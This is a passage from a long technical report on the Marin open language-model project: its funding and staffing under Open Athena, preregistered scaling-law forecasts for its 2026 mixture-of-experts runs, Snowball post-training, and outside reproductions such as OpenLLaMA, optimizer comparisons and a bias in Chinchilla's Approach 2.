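Marin's experience also gives reason to doubt that publishing failures saves other developers money. The OLMo team and Google DeepMind had already reported that QK-Norm prevents spikes, and the OLMo team had written about the importance of shuffling. Marin's developers knew about QK-Norm but decided they didn't need it, because their 8B model and early trials had trained smoothly. They blame "hubris". Published failures help only readers who believe the same thing could happen to them, and a smooth trial run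 is a strong reason to think it won't.

### From one engineer to ten

By June 2025, Marin had one full-time research engineer, apparently Hall, and a few doctoral students who advised when they had time away from their dissertations. This engineer kept the 32B run going while working mostly on other Marin projects. The run began on four groups of TPUs that Google could reclaim at any time, dropped to three when spare machines became scarce, and moved at step 21,010 to an older machine reserved for the team.

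The Google Open Source Blog presented this as proof of how much a tiny team can do with Google's chips and software. But nine months later, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that one full-time person was not enough to look after a large run on "cobbled-together infrastructure", and that the model "somehow limped across the finish line". The team had accidentally disabled a safeguard and trained on an outdated file, and a second engineer with time to check the settings might have caught either mistake.

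Jeff Hammerbacher, the chief executive of Open Athena, then offered to take Marin in. Open Athena is a nonprofit that Hammerbacher, David Siegel, Mike Abbott and Jared Crooks founded in 2024 to give academic researchers access to frontier AI. Marin joined in the summer of 2025, and within about a year its full-time staff grew from one to ten. Hall missed the preparations for the 535-billion-parameter run, which began in August 2026, because he was on holiday and then ill with chikungunya. His colleagues launched it without him, which he says would have been impossible a year earlier.

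All of Marin's full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, according to the nonprofit's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Hall says support from Hammerbacher and Siegel, Open Athena's chairman, made this growth possible. Google's TPU Research Cloud supplied the computing for the 8B and 32B models. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation is paying for the 2026 run, which uses NVIDIA graphics processors at the cloud company CoreWeave. Jensen Huang is NVIDIA's chief executive. Hall says the grant supports Marin's computing for a year.

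Levanter's documentation guarantees bit-for-bit repeatability only on TPUs, so Marin may have lost some of it by moving to graphics processors when its donor changed.

Stanford's role is now mainly intellectual. Liang still leads Marin as a Stanford professor, and the 32B model's card gives Hall's Stanford address and links to CRFM's copy of the training code. But the university doesn't employ the full-time engineers, and the largest donation of computing power came from outside Stanford, so it is more accurate to describe Marin as founded at Stanford than as a Stanford project.

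### Can anyone keep paying for this?

Ai2 is the closest comparison, and in June 2026 reports circulated that it was ending its series of OLMo models trained from scratch. Ai2's own announcements neither confirm this nor rule it out. In May it had switched on a new computing cluster, part of a $152 million project funded by the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA, and the Olmo team's research lead named "scaled pretraining" among his plans. In October, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a small part of the parameters. The release suggests that Ai2 intends to train more large models, though it isn't itself a new model. Ai2's news list for August to November contains no notice that the series has ended.

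Nathan Lambert, who led much of the post-training for OLMo, left Ai2 in 2026. In *Farewell Ai2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he refers to a "rebuild" and writes that he never got another big post-training project going after Olmo 3. He also thinks fully open post-training is as far behind as it has ever been, and is falling further behind. On 2 October, according to Interconnects, he announced Trillium Labs, which aims at "fostering the open science of frontier AI". In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk he gave as Trillium's executive director, Lambert (2026) said that the resources needed were rapidly putting complete post-training out of reach, but that enough money and commitment could solve this. Trillium is evidence that people still want to do the work, but it is only two months old, so it is too early to tell whether they can sustain it.

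Commercial developers face the same costs. Arcee AI, an American start-up, spent about $20 million, roughly half the venture capital it had raised, on an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. Arcee also ran into instability and, because it was short of time, tried six fixes at once, so like Marin it has difficulty telling which one worked. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reported in August 2026 that the American open-weight field remains small outside NVIDIA and the start-ups it backs.

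NVIDIA is the exception, with more than 500 people involved in its Nemotron models, according to an Interconnects interview. It has over $100 billion in commitments for data centres and cloud capacity over five years, and expects a growing share to go towards training open models, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*. It also has a commercial reason to continue, because open models create demand for its chips from many customers, which makes it less dependent on a few large ones that might design their own. But that reason doesn't require full openness, and Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models* that NVIDIA releases much, but not all, of Nemotron's training data.

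Marin and Ai2 therefore depend heavily on NVIDIA and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. NVIDIA provided $77 million of Ai2's $152 million and made the dataset used for nearly all of Marin 32B's pretraining. Huang's foundation pays for Marin's largest run. Huang resigned in November 2026, which Lambert called a major setback for American open models, but returned after 11 days. His foundation is separate from NVIDIA, so Marin's grant was not necessarily at risk.

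Several people have proposed a consortium to spread the cost. Lambert began to think one was inevitable after a conversation with Liang, and in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* he calls it the only stable long-term way to fund open models near the frontier. argmin's *Public Intelligence*, a blog post from July 2026, calls for a similar arrangement to fund models whose training text is also open. It argues that each member's share would be tiny, since some Chinese models arguably cost less than $10 million to train. That figure probably understates the bill, because if 82% of the effort goes into exploration, the whole project costs more than five times as much as the final run.

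The nearest thing so far is the Nemotron Coalition, which NVIDIA launched in March 2026. Its partners in building Nemotron 4 Super include Mistral, Perplexity and Nous Research, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*. Lambert sees it as an attempt to start a consortium inside one wealthy company, which would leave open models with the same main backer.

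## The 2026 runs: forecasts published before training

Marin changed the recipes of its 8B and 32B models so often during training that nobody could have predicted their final loss. In 2026 the team began settling the recipe on small models first, using them to forecast a large model's loss, and publishing the forecast before training the large model. A scaling law fitted after the result is known proves little, because a researcher can try several formulas and keep the one that fits best. Preregistering the forecast prevents this. During training, a loss that strays from the forecast is also an early sign of a fault.

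### How small runs predict a large one

The method comes from Delphi, a family of models that Marin released in May 2026, with training budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, according to its model card, Marin's *About Delphi*.

The first task is to find the best model size for each compute budget. By the usual estimate, training takes $6ND$ operations for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, so at a fixed budget a larger model trains on less text. Loss is higher when the model is too small to learn enough from its text or too large to train on enough of it. Researchers usually train several sizes at the same budget, plot the loss against the logarithm of the size, and fit a parabola. Its lowest point is their estimate of the best size.

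Some of the points are far from the minimum. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, one Delphi model with 6.7 billion parameters used $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to train on only 7 billion tokens, or about one per parameter. The largest Delphi model was trained on 25 per parameter. At that ratio, the best model for the smaller budget would have 1.4 billion parameters and train on 35 billion tokens, so the 6.7-billion-parameter model is nearly five times too big. A fit needs points on both sides of the minimum, but the parabola is only a second-order approximation to the real curve, as *Systematic Biases in IsoFLOP Parabola Fits* explains, and distant points can pull the estimate to one side.

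The next task is to fit a curve through the best loss at each budget. A common formula is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the compute and $E$ is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer spent, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Here is an example with budgets from Delphi's range and invented losses:

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Loss above $E = 1.80$ |
|---|---|---|
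| $3 \times 10^{18}$ | 3.300 | 1.500 |
| $3 \times 10^{19}$ | 2.850 | 1.050 |
| $3 \times 10^{20}$ | 2.535 | 0.735 |
| $10^{23}$ (forecast) | 2.099 | 0.299 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the last column by 0.7, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.155. The target budget is 333 (about $10^{2.52}$) times the largest one in the fit, so the remaining gap should be $0.735 \times 0.7^{2.52} = 0.299$, and the forecast is 2.099.

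Marin reports that its real forecast for the largest Delphi model was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run itself. In the example, that would mean a result between 2.095 and 2.103. This accuracy is hard to achieve because a slight change in one small run can shift the forecast much more. If the middle run in the table had come out at 2.84 instead of 2.85, the best-fitting $E$ would rise to 1.93 and the forecast to 2.148, an error of 2.3%. A real fit uses many more runs, so such errors partly cancel out. Marin also trained models at $10^{21}$, $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOP that it kept out of the fit, and used several random seeds, which makes a lucky match less likely.

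Stating errors as percentages of the total loss makes forecasts look more precise than they are, because no amount of compute can remove most of the loss. On the example curve, a model whose loss was 0.2% above its forecast would be about as good as one trained with 9% less compute. A 1% miss would be like losing a third of the compute. Marin's later forecasts came within 1%, so they may have been much less accurate than Delphi's.

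### Settings that scale with the model

A curve fitted to small runs can predict the loss of a large run only if the large run is as well tuned as the small ones. A badly chosen learning rate would raise the large run's loss above the curve even if the curve was right. Delphi therefore uses formulas to choose its training settings as well as to predict its loss. For example, the learning rate includes the factor $(T_0/T)^{0.3}$, where $T$ is the number of training tokens and $T_0$ is 2.5 billion. The factor is 0.74 for the model trained on 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for the one trained on 628 billion.

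Marin also changed the optimizer for Delphi to AdamH, which adds a constraint called Hyperball to the common optimizer Adam. After each update, AdamH scales most of the model's weight matrices back to the overall magnitude they had at the start of training. This makes weight decay unnecessary, so the team has one fewer setting to tune at each scale. The constraint also prevents the most direct form of the problem in Marin 8B, whose last weight matrix grew out of control.

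Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss, and the 0.2% figure applies only to loss. A small model might assign the right answer to the ferry problem, 882, a probability of one in 10,000, and a larger model might assign it one in 100, but both would still fail the question almost every time. According to Marin's card, scores stay near chance below about $10^{21}$ FLOP, which is more compute than any model used to fit the forecast. The team therefore predicts the probabilities of correct answers with a scaling law, then converts them into scores for MMLU, GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval using an S-shaped curve fitted to other models. The conversion assumes that a new model turns probabilities into correct answers at the same rate as the older ones. That assumption can fail, as it did in Marin's 32B run, where the prompt format sharply lowered the GSM8K score.

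### The move to mixture of experts

Every Delphi model is dense, meaning that each token passes through all of the parameters. Marin's later models are mixtures of experts. In most layers of such a model, many small networks, the experts, replace one large one. A router gives each expert $i$ a score for the current token $x$ and picks the few with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs:

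$$y = \sum_{m} S_m(x) + \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} g_i\, E_i(x).$$

The $S_m$ are shared experts that process every token, the $E_i$ are the chosen experts, and the weights $g_i$ come from the router's scores. In Marin's 535B model, the chosen experts' weights add up to 2.5. If the router chose only two experts, with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, their weights would be 2.0 and 0.5. The model can store much more than a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic per token.

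The first large run of this kind, in spring 2026, had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active for each token. It used about $10^{23}$ FLOP on a trillion tokens, the same compute as the largest Delphi model. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the forecast loss as 2.252. Backlist, the aggregator that carried his post, said in its summary that the actual loss was better than forecast, and Hall puts it within 1% of the forecast. If both are right, the final loss was between about 2.229 and 2.252.

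Hall also reports a speed-up over the dense Delphi recipe of 6.7 times in theory and 3.6 times in practice on the TPU v4, an older Google chip. Such speed-ups normally compare the compute that two recipes need to reach the same loss. If this one does, the theoretical figure counts only arithmetic, while the practical one also reflects how efficiently the chips performed it. The ratio of the two suggests that the chips did useful arithmetic at only about 54% of the rate they reached with the dense models. Mixtures of experts are slower in this sense because the experts sit on different chips, so the program has to send tokens to them and collect the results.

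The larger speed-up is uncertain because it relies on extending the dense scaling law instead of training a dense model. A dense model that matched the 129B run would need about $6.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, well beyond the largest Delphi run, and a small error in the law becomes a large error in the speed-up. On the example curve, 6.7 times the compute lowers the loss by only 3.6%, so if the dense forecast were 1% too high, the true speed-up would be about 3.8. The figure also compares two complete recipes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the experts and how much from other improvements. It's reasonable to believe the new recipe is several times more efficient, but not to rely on the exact factor.

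### Planning the 535B run

The four runs compare as follows, with compute from the usual estimate:

| Run | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi | 25 billion | 25 billion | 0.63 trillion | 25 | $9 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 129B | 129 billion | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 63 | $1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 5,000 | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ |
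| 535B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 780 | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

The 535B run used roughly 20 times the compute of any of the other three, and is comparable in scale to what a commercial start-up can manage. Arcee's largest open-weight model has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). That comes to about half the compute of the 535B run.

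Larry Dial led the design of the model. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists three goals: to train the best possible model by December on 768 NVIDIA GB200 chips, to show that Marin could train a large mixture of experts stably and predictably, and to provide a base for later work on post-training. The chips arrived on 15 July, several weeks early. The plan allowed about 25 days of preparation, 80 days of training and 15 days in reserve. Every week the team asked whether spending another week making the code faster would produce a better model than starting training at once.

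Each layer has 384 experts. The router picks eight for each token, and two more process every token. The team had trained earlier mixtures of experts without loss spikes, so Dial wanted a strong reason to depart from their design in any way. The model also uses QK-Norm, which rescued the 32B run. The 32B model learned its multipliers, but this model fixes the multiplier at 1.3 so that training can no longer raise the limit on the attention scores.

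The team fitted a formula for the learning rate too:

$$\eta = 0.0876 \times T^{-0.346} \times H^{-0.345} \times \sqrt{B}.$$

Here $T$ is the total number of tokens, $H$ is the width of the model (the number of values it keeps for each token) and $B$ is the number of tokens in a batch. With 18 trillion tokens, a width of 6,144 and 46.1 million tokens per batch, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.00076 for the parts of the model that use Adam. Most of the matrices use a version of Muon, the optimizer that had not fixed the problems in the 32B run. Their learning rate is 13/3 times as high, or about 0.0033. The learning rate rises for the first 1% of the run and then falls in a straight line to 5% of its peak. This schedule requires the length of the run to be fixed in advance, which was not the case for the 8B run.

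Published accounts differ on the size of the run. Dial counts 768 chips, while Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports 11 of NVIDIA's NVL72 systems. Each system has 72 graphics processors, for a total of 792. Ten systems would have been too few for 768, so the other 24 were probably spares. Huxiu also noticed that Liang announced 18.75 trillion tokens while the project's GitHub page listed 18 trillion. Dial, writing after the run ended, gives 18 trillion, and the 4% difference would hardly affect the loss. Liang's figure of $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for the whole run is a little above the usual estimate, which omits some of the arithmetic in the attention step.

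### Faults found before launch

Dial worried most about problems nobody had thought of. In the month before launch, the team ran as many experiments as it could on the new chips and checked the charts by eye. It found at least three faults that could have damaged the run.

The first was a numerical error. When the last matrix was split across chips, the program sometimes miscalculated its size, making the measured value collapse. This happened in about one in ten runs on the new processors, at about one step in 10,000. A short test could easily miss it, but the full run had about 390,000 steps, so at that rate it might have hit the error about 39 times. The team rewrote the calculation.

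The second involved the embedding, the table that turns each token into numbers. The team first applied the Hyperball constraint to it, which seemed to work. But in a small test model, raising the embedding's learning rate by a fifth increased the largest spike in its gradient from 6 times the typical value to about 60 times. Raising the rate by two-fifths took the spike to about 700 times. The original setting was close to instability, so the team removed the constraint from the embedding. Deliberately making conditions worse, as in this trial, reveals much more about the margin of safety than the smooth trials before the 32B run did.

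The third was z-loss again. Without this penalty, the loss diverged in models trained on very large amounts of text for their size. Hyperball stopped the last matrix from growing, but a scaling factor just before it still grew and had the same effect on the model's output. Huxiu reports that the gradient norm climbed above 4 in longer runs before the team restored the penalty. In some of the small models, the gradient norm also rose for the first 40% of training and then fell as the learning rate came down. Having seen this, the team would know not to stop the large run if its gradient norm did the same.

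The team also had to deal with dropped tokens. Each expert can process a limited number of tokens per batch. If the limit is 1,000 and the router sends 1,300, the program may skip that expert for the other 300. The two shared experts reduce the harm because they still process every token. Dropping is worse with long passages, because a batch of the same total size then contains fewer separate texts and the load on the experts is less even. A batch of 46.1 million tokens holds about 11,000 passages of 4,096 tokens but only about 700 of 65,536. In earlier experiments, according to Huxiu, lengthening the passages in this way raised the share of dropped tokens from about 7% to about 40%. Marin found no existing software that ran experts efficiently on NVIDIA's chips under JAX, so it wrote its own. It also started with short passages, and got the share down to about 3%.

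### The Paloma forecast

Marin made its forecast from a ladder of four small mixtures of experts. The smallest had 1.6 billion parameters (61 million active) and the largest 27.7 billion (about 1.2 billion active). Together they used about 1% of the main run's compute. Marin forecast performance on Paloma, the collection of text from many domains that the RedPajama team also used. Open Athena says the forecast was based on runs 300 times smaller. If that refers to compute, the largest model on the ladder was trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,000 per active parameter. That is close to the ratio in the main run, so the forecast only had to extrapolate to a larger model trained at a similar ratio.

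The run started in mid-August. Huxiu reports that if serious trouble arose in the first quarter, the plan was to cut the total number of tokens and adjust the learning rate and data to fit. On 3 September Hall wrote that the run was going "almost boringly well" and was in line with the predictions. When hardware failed, the system restarted by itself, and the team hadn't needed to set up an alarm to wake anyone. Pretraining finished on 5 November, nearly four weeks ahead of the planned 1 December.

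Hall's remark covers only the first few weeks, and a run can finish smoothly without meeting its forecast. The final score on Paloma is also a less clean test than Delphi's, because the team altered the run along the way. Dial's chart marks five changes:

- a new method of sending tokens to the experts, in which chips can exchange unequal amounts;
- an update to the data mix;
- a second phase of data;
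- an extension of the passages from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000;
- a further extension to 65,000.

The team probably planned the second data phase from the start, since Huxiu reported in August that the last 20% of the tokens would go to a separate stage of training. It may have planned the longer passages too. But Open Athena acknowledged in September that the team would keep improving the model, so it called the forecast a "lower bound on performance".

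A bound is easier to satisfy than a forecast. Suppose the scaling law was 1% too optimistic and the later improvements lowered the loss by 2%. The model would beat its forecast, so the law would appear to have succeeded even though it was wrong. A miss would be more informative, but it wouldn't prove the law wrong, because a data mix chosen to help a model use tools or write software could make it worse at predicting other kinds of text in Paloma. Training data can have a large effect on Paloma loss. In the RedPajama team's small experiment, the model trained on C4 had about 7% higher loss on Paloma than the one trained on an unfiltered crawl.

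Two methods would give a cleaner test from the same run. One is to compare the loss with the forecast just before the first unplanned change, since the ladder predicts the loss throughout training. The other is to retrain the small models with the changes included and see what the law would then have predicted. This second forecast would come after the result, though, so outsiders would have to trust that nobody had tuned it. Marin's public logs and code let anyone with enough computing power do both, and the first needs almost none.

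Open Athena calls this the largest open and live training run in history. Huxiu points out that BigScience had already shown BLOOM's training live in 2022. Publishing a numerical forecast is a more demanding kind of openness than showing a live chart, because the run can miss the forecast.

### Snowball and the shortage of data for post-training

Marin had spent little effort on post-training before 2026. Its first serious attempt was Snowball, a mixture of experts with 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. The pretraining ran on TPUs, finished within 1% of its forecast loss, and had no loss spikes. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that the base model beats Marin 32B on the tests that the older model launched with, using about a tenth of the compute. Both the data and the design improved between the two models, so the comparison doesn't show which contributed more.

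Open Athena released Snowball v0.1, the post-trained version, on 29 October 2026. The team had made more than 100 post-trained variants by then and recorded the data, code and reasoning behind each one. The released model descends from 14 of them, counting itself, through 15 connections and four techniques. One is supervised fine-tuning, which the team had already used on the 8B model. The other three work as follows:

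- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt a problem many times while a program checks the results. For the ferry problem, training would make the attempts that ended in 882 more likely.
- Final-token preference optimization teaches the model to prefer one next token over another at a particular point in a text.
- Model merging combines the weights of several models. If a weight is 0.30 in one model and 0.50 in another, a simple average would be 0.40.

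Fourteen models with one parent each would need only 13 connections, so the extra ones must come from merging. This family tree is a new kind of record for Marin. Each generation was better overall, but most of the variants got worse on at least some benchmarks, and those regressions couldn't be seen from the released weights alone.

The main obstacle was data for reinforcement learning. Feuer says very little high-quality data of this kind is public. Pretraining text is easy to collect because it is already on the web, but reinforcement learning needs problems with a reliable way to check the answer. The answer to the ferry problem can be checked against a single number. Training a model to fix software requires the broken program, an environment in which it runs, and tests that pass only when the fault is gone. Few people publish such packages. Other small laboratories buy them from brokers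 under terms that keep them private, and hire large engineering teams to build their own training software. Marin couldn't use private data and remain fully open, so it worked with data it could publish. It built its software from two open-source projects, SkyRL and Harbor. The shortage of public data is a concrete reason for Lambert's view that fully open post-training is falling behind.

Three researchers from outside Stanford and Open Athena contributed to Snowball: two from the University of California, Berkeley, and one from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Feuer says it was the first time outsiders had made substantial contributions to a Marin model.

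### How far behind is it?

The team published an evaluation policy that specifies which benchmarks count and how to combine the results, so that anyone can check its claims. Under this policy, the team ranks the models on each benchmark and averages the ranks, so lower is better. Snowball averages 8.13, and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS averages 8.93. Feuer describes the two as equal in quality and estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, almost fifteen months before Snowball, which may explain the upper end of the range.

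The ranking can't measure the gap very precisely. Two models differ significantly only if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6n}},$$

where $k$ is the number of models, $n$ the number of benchmarks, and $q$ a constant that depends on $k$ and the chosen level of confidence. Here the critical difference is 4.14, five times the gap between Snowball and GPT-OSS. The team would need about 27 times as many benchmarks for a gap that small to count. "GPT-OSS-level" is a fair description of two models that the test can't tell apart, but the same test would also fail to separate Snowball from models that are noticeably better or worse.

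The estimate also depends on what counts as a similar size. Snowball has far more parameters than the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, although it uses few of them for each token. If the team had compared it with models that take up as much memory, the estimated lag might have been longer.

A second comparison adjusts for the compute that went into each model. Snowball comes first, with an average rank of 5.18 compared with 8.29 for GPT-OSS-20B, but its lead over the second-placed model isn't statistically significant. Feuer calls the science behind such adjustments immature and uses them mainly to improve forecasts of benchmark scores. A high adjusted rank suggests that Marin uses its compute well, but someone choosing a model to download will care about the unadjusted scores.

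Feuer says all the information needed to reproduce Snowball is on GitHub and Discord, and has promised a full technical report for November. A single report would be much easier for an outsider to follow than scattered discussions of 100 variants. Marin also intends to post-train the 535B model, and will have to find public data for that too.

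## What outsiders have been able to reproduce and correct

Feuer says everything needed to reproduce Snowball is public, but "reproduce" can mean at least three things, and each needs different artefacts.

| What the outsider does | What she needs | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the same code to get the same numbers | Code, data, configuration, seeds, software versions and the same kind of chips | The published record is complete and accurate |
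| Rebuilds the result independently | A detailed description or the data itself, and published scores to compare with | The result doesn't depend on one team's software or on something it forgot to record |
| Tests the conclusion under other conditions | Working code and data, the original settings, and enough computing to train again | The conclusion holds for other seeds, sizes, datasets or settings |

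A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, an exact rerun of Marin's discarded 32B cooldown would use the same contaminated file and the same faulty shuffle.

### Rebuilding LLaMA with RedPajama

OpenLLaMA was an early independent attempt to rebuild LLaMA. Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu of Berkeley AI Research trained its models on RedPajama to see whether the rebuilt data would produce similar results. The Decoder's *OpenLLaMA is a fully open-source LLM, now ready for business* (2023) first covered the project on 5 May 2023, less than three weeks after Together announced the dataset.

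Geng and Liu trained their 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, as many as LLaMA-7B, and copied LLaMA's architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. They used a different dataset and also trained their own tokenizer, although the model's page, OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA*, describes the dataset as the only difference between the two setups. They later said the tokenizer was unsuitable for code, so the comparison can't show much about programming.

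OpenLLaMA averaged 0.55 on EleutherAI's evaluation suite, compared with 0.53 for LLaMA-7B, but its lead depends on three doubtful rows of the published table. Two look garbled. In the third, one version of the easy science test, LLaMA has the same oddly low score that it had in the RedPajama team's results. Without these rows, both models average 0.536, and LLaMA leads on ten of the remaining 18 measures and OpenLLaMA on eight.

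So RedPajama was good enough to produce a model about as capable as LLaMA on these tests. This doesn't explain why the RedPajama team's own 7-billion-parameter model fell short on HELM. That model had also tied with LLaMA on EleutherAI's suite, and OpenLM Research's comparison doesn't include HELM. A HELM score for OpenLLaMA would help show whether the data was at fault.

Geng and Liu also left two tests, CB and WSC, out of the average because their model did so well on them that they suspected the training data contained the test questions. Since RedPajama was public, anyone could search it for those questions.

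### Optimizers after fair tuning

Researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW, the optimizer that most language model developers use, often claiming that theirs train models twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them as part of the Marin project. Marin's founders, Hall and Liang, are both co-authors, so this was Marin checking other people's results.

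They suspected that earlier researchers had tuned the new optimizer carefully and AdamW hardly at all. One common baseline copied its learning rate from OpenAI's GPT-3. Changing only that setting made AdamW up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model, a speedup as large as the one usually claimed for new optimizers.

Their own comparison had three stages:

- For models of up to about 500 million parameters, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. In one example with AdamW, a longer warm-up reduced the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch brought it to 3.263.
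- They worked out which settings needed to change with the size of the model or the amount of data, and tuned only those in six further combinations of size and data.
- They fitted formulas to the best settings and used them to train models with 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW at that size improved the loss by less than 0.003, so the formulas seem to have worked, at least for AdamW.

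They measured speed in tokens. If a new optimizer reaches a given loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

| Optimizer | Speed-up first claimed | Up to about 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | About 1.3, and never above 1.4 | About 1.1 |
| Soap | 1.4 | About 1.3, and never above 1.4 | About 1.1 |
| Mars | 2 | Below 1.2 on average for optimizers of this type | Not tested |
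| Cautious AdamW | 2 | Below 1.2 on average for optimizers of this type | Not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | No significant gain | Not tested |

Soap's inventors had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim was the closest to what Wen and colleagues found. At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining gain in loss did not raise benchmark scores. AdamW averaged 67.15 and Muon 66.98.

It helps to have the original code because readers of the Sophia paper alone would have thought its comparison with AdamW was fair. Sophia's inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their program did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it should have been.

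Wen and colleagues published their code and run logs, but a study by Semenov and colleagues that appeared at about the same time reached a different conclusion, finding that Mars beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size. Mars has an advantage when batches are small, and Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

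*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from a group at New York University, disputes the more important finding, that the gains fade as models grow. The group trained models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW across that range. They derived rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay as a model gets wider. When they scaled these settings incorrectly, the gains quickly disappeared.

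Their explanation is plausible. For Muon, Wen and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate as models grew, while Qiu and colleagues also reduced the weight decay in proportion to the model's width. The two groups also used different data, so this may not fully explain their different results. The disagreement is also small when measured in loss. Qiu and colleagues point out that loss can fall so slowly with compute that a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in compute. By that rule, speed-ups of 1.1 and 1.4 differ by only about 1.2% in loss.

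In Marin's own study, Wen and colleagues predicted from fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, yet Dial chose a version of Muon for most of the 535B model's matrices. Nobody trained the same model with AdamW, so the run can't show which optimizer is better. But Marin now uses Muon with an extra constraint, Hyperball, and a learning rate fitted for the purpose, so the earlier prediction may not apply.

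### An error in a standard method

The usual way to find the best model size is to fit a parabola. This method comes from DeepMind's 2022 paper on its Chinchilla model, which calls it Approach 2, and Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon have all used it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Open Athena and the University of Michigan, found that the method can give the wrong answer even when the data contains no noise.

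They started from a formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is for having too little text. At a fixed budget, one penalty falls as the other rises. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the loss rises equally fast on both sides of the best size (on a logarithmic scale), and the lowest point of the parabola is in the right place. If they differ, the loss is steeper on one side, and because a parabola is symmetrical, its lowest point moves away from the true one.

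Czech and colleagues generated noise-free data from formulas like this and applied Approach 2 to it. When the two exponents were equal, the answer was exact. With the exponents published for Chinchilla, 0.34 and 0.28, and model sizes from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size, they report an error of 4.1%. With more unequal exponents, 0.46 and 0.15, the error was 8.5%. These percentages understate the problem because they measure the error in the logarithm of a constant. In tokens, the method recommends about 5% too little text in the Chinchilla case and 23% too little in the other. The percentage shortfall is the same at every budget, so adding larger runs to the fit doesn't remove it.

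Czech and colleagues then looked at Llama 3. Meta had released that model's weights but not the data points behind its scaling law, so they recovered the points from the coordinates stored in a figure in Meta's paper. They reran Meta's analysis on these points, without repeating the training, and their Approach 2 fit gave an exponent of 0.5368, which matches Meta's reported 0.537 to three decimal places.

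Fitting the whole formula directly to the same points gave a different recommendation. At the compute budget of the largest Llama 3 model, the recommended amount of training text was about 60% higher with Approach 2 than with the direct fit, so the recommended model was smaller. Czech and colleagues estimate that this wasted 6.5% of the compute, worth $1.4 million, with a plausible range from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

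The dollar figure is probably too low. It is supposed to be based on NVIDIA's H100 chips running at half their peak speed, but it implies about 990 trillion operations a second per chip, which is the H100's full peak in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. At half that rate, the waste would be about $2.8 million. The 6.5% is also uncertain, because it comes from comparing two fitted curves and nobody has trained the larger alternative to Llama 3.

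The lopsided curve also accounts for little of the Llama 3 error. When the team simulated Llama 3 with its nearly equal exponents and deliberately off-centre model sizes, the waste was only 0.2%. Most of the real error came from budgets where the tested sizes weren't centred on the best one, or where the curve was too flat to have a clear minimum. Once the team removed those budgets, the two methods nearly agreed. Developers using Approach 2 can avoid much of the error by choosing the sizes better.

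Direct fitting has a reputation for instability because it must find five numbers at once. Czech and colleagues noticed that once you choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the formula is linear in $E$, $A$ and $B$, so simple algebra gives the best values for those three. The program then searches over only two numbers, few enough to try every combination on a fine grid. They published the code.

This correction is good evidence for publishing the results of small runs, which are easy for a developer to share, but weaker evidence for full openness, because the team made it using only one figure from a paper.

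### Ten versions of the same model

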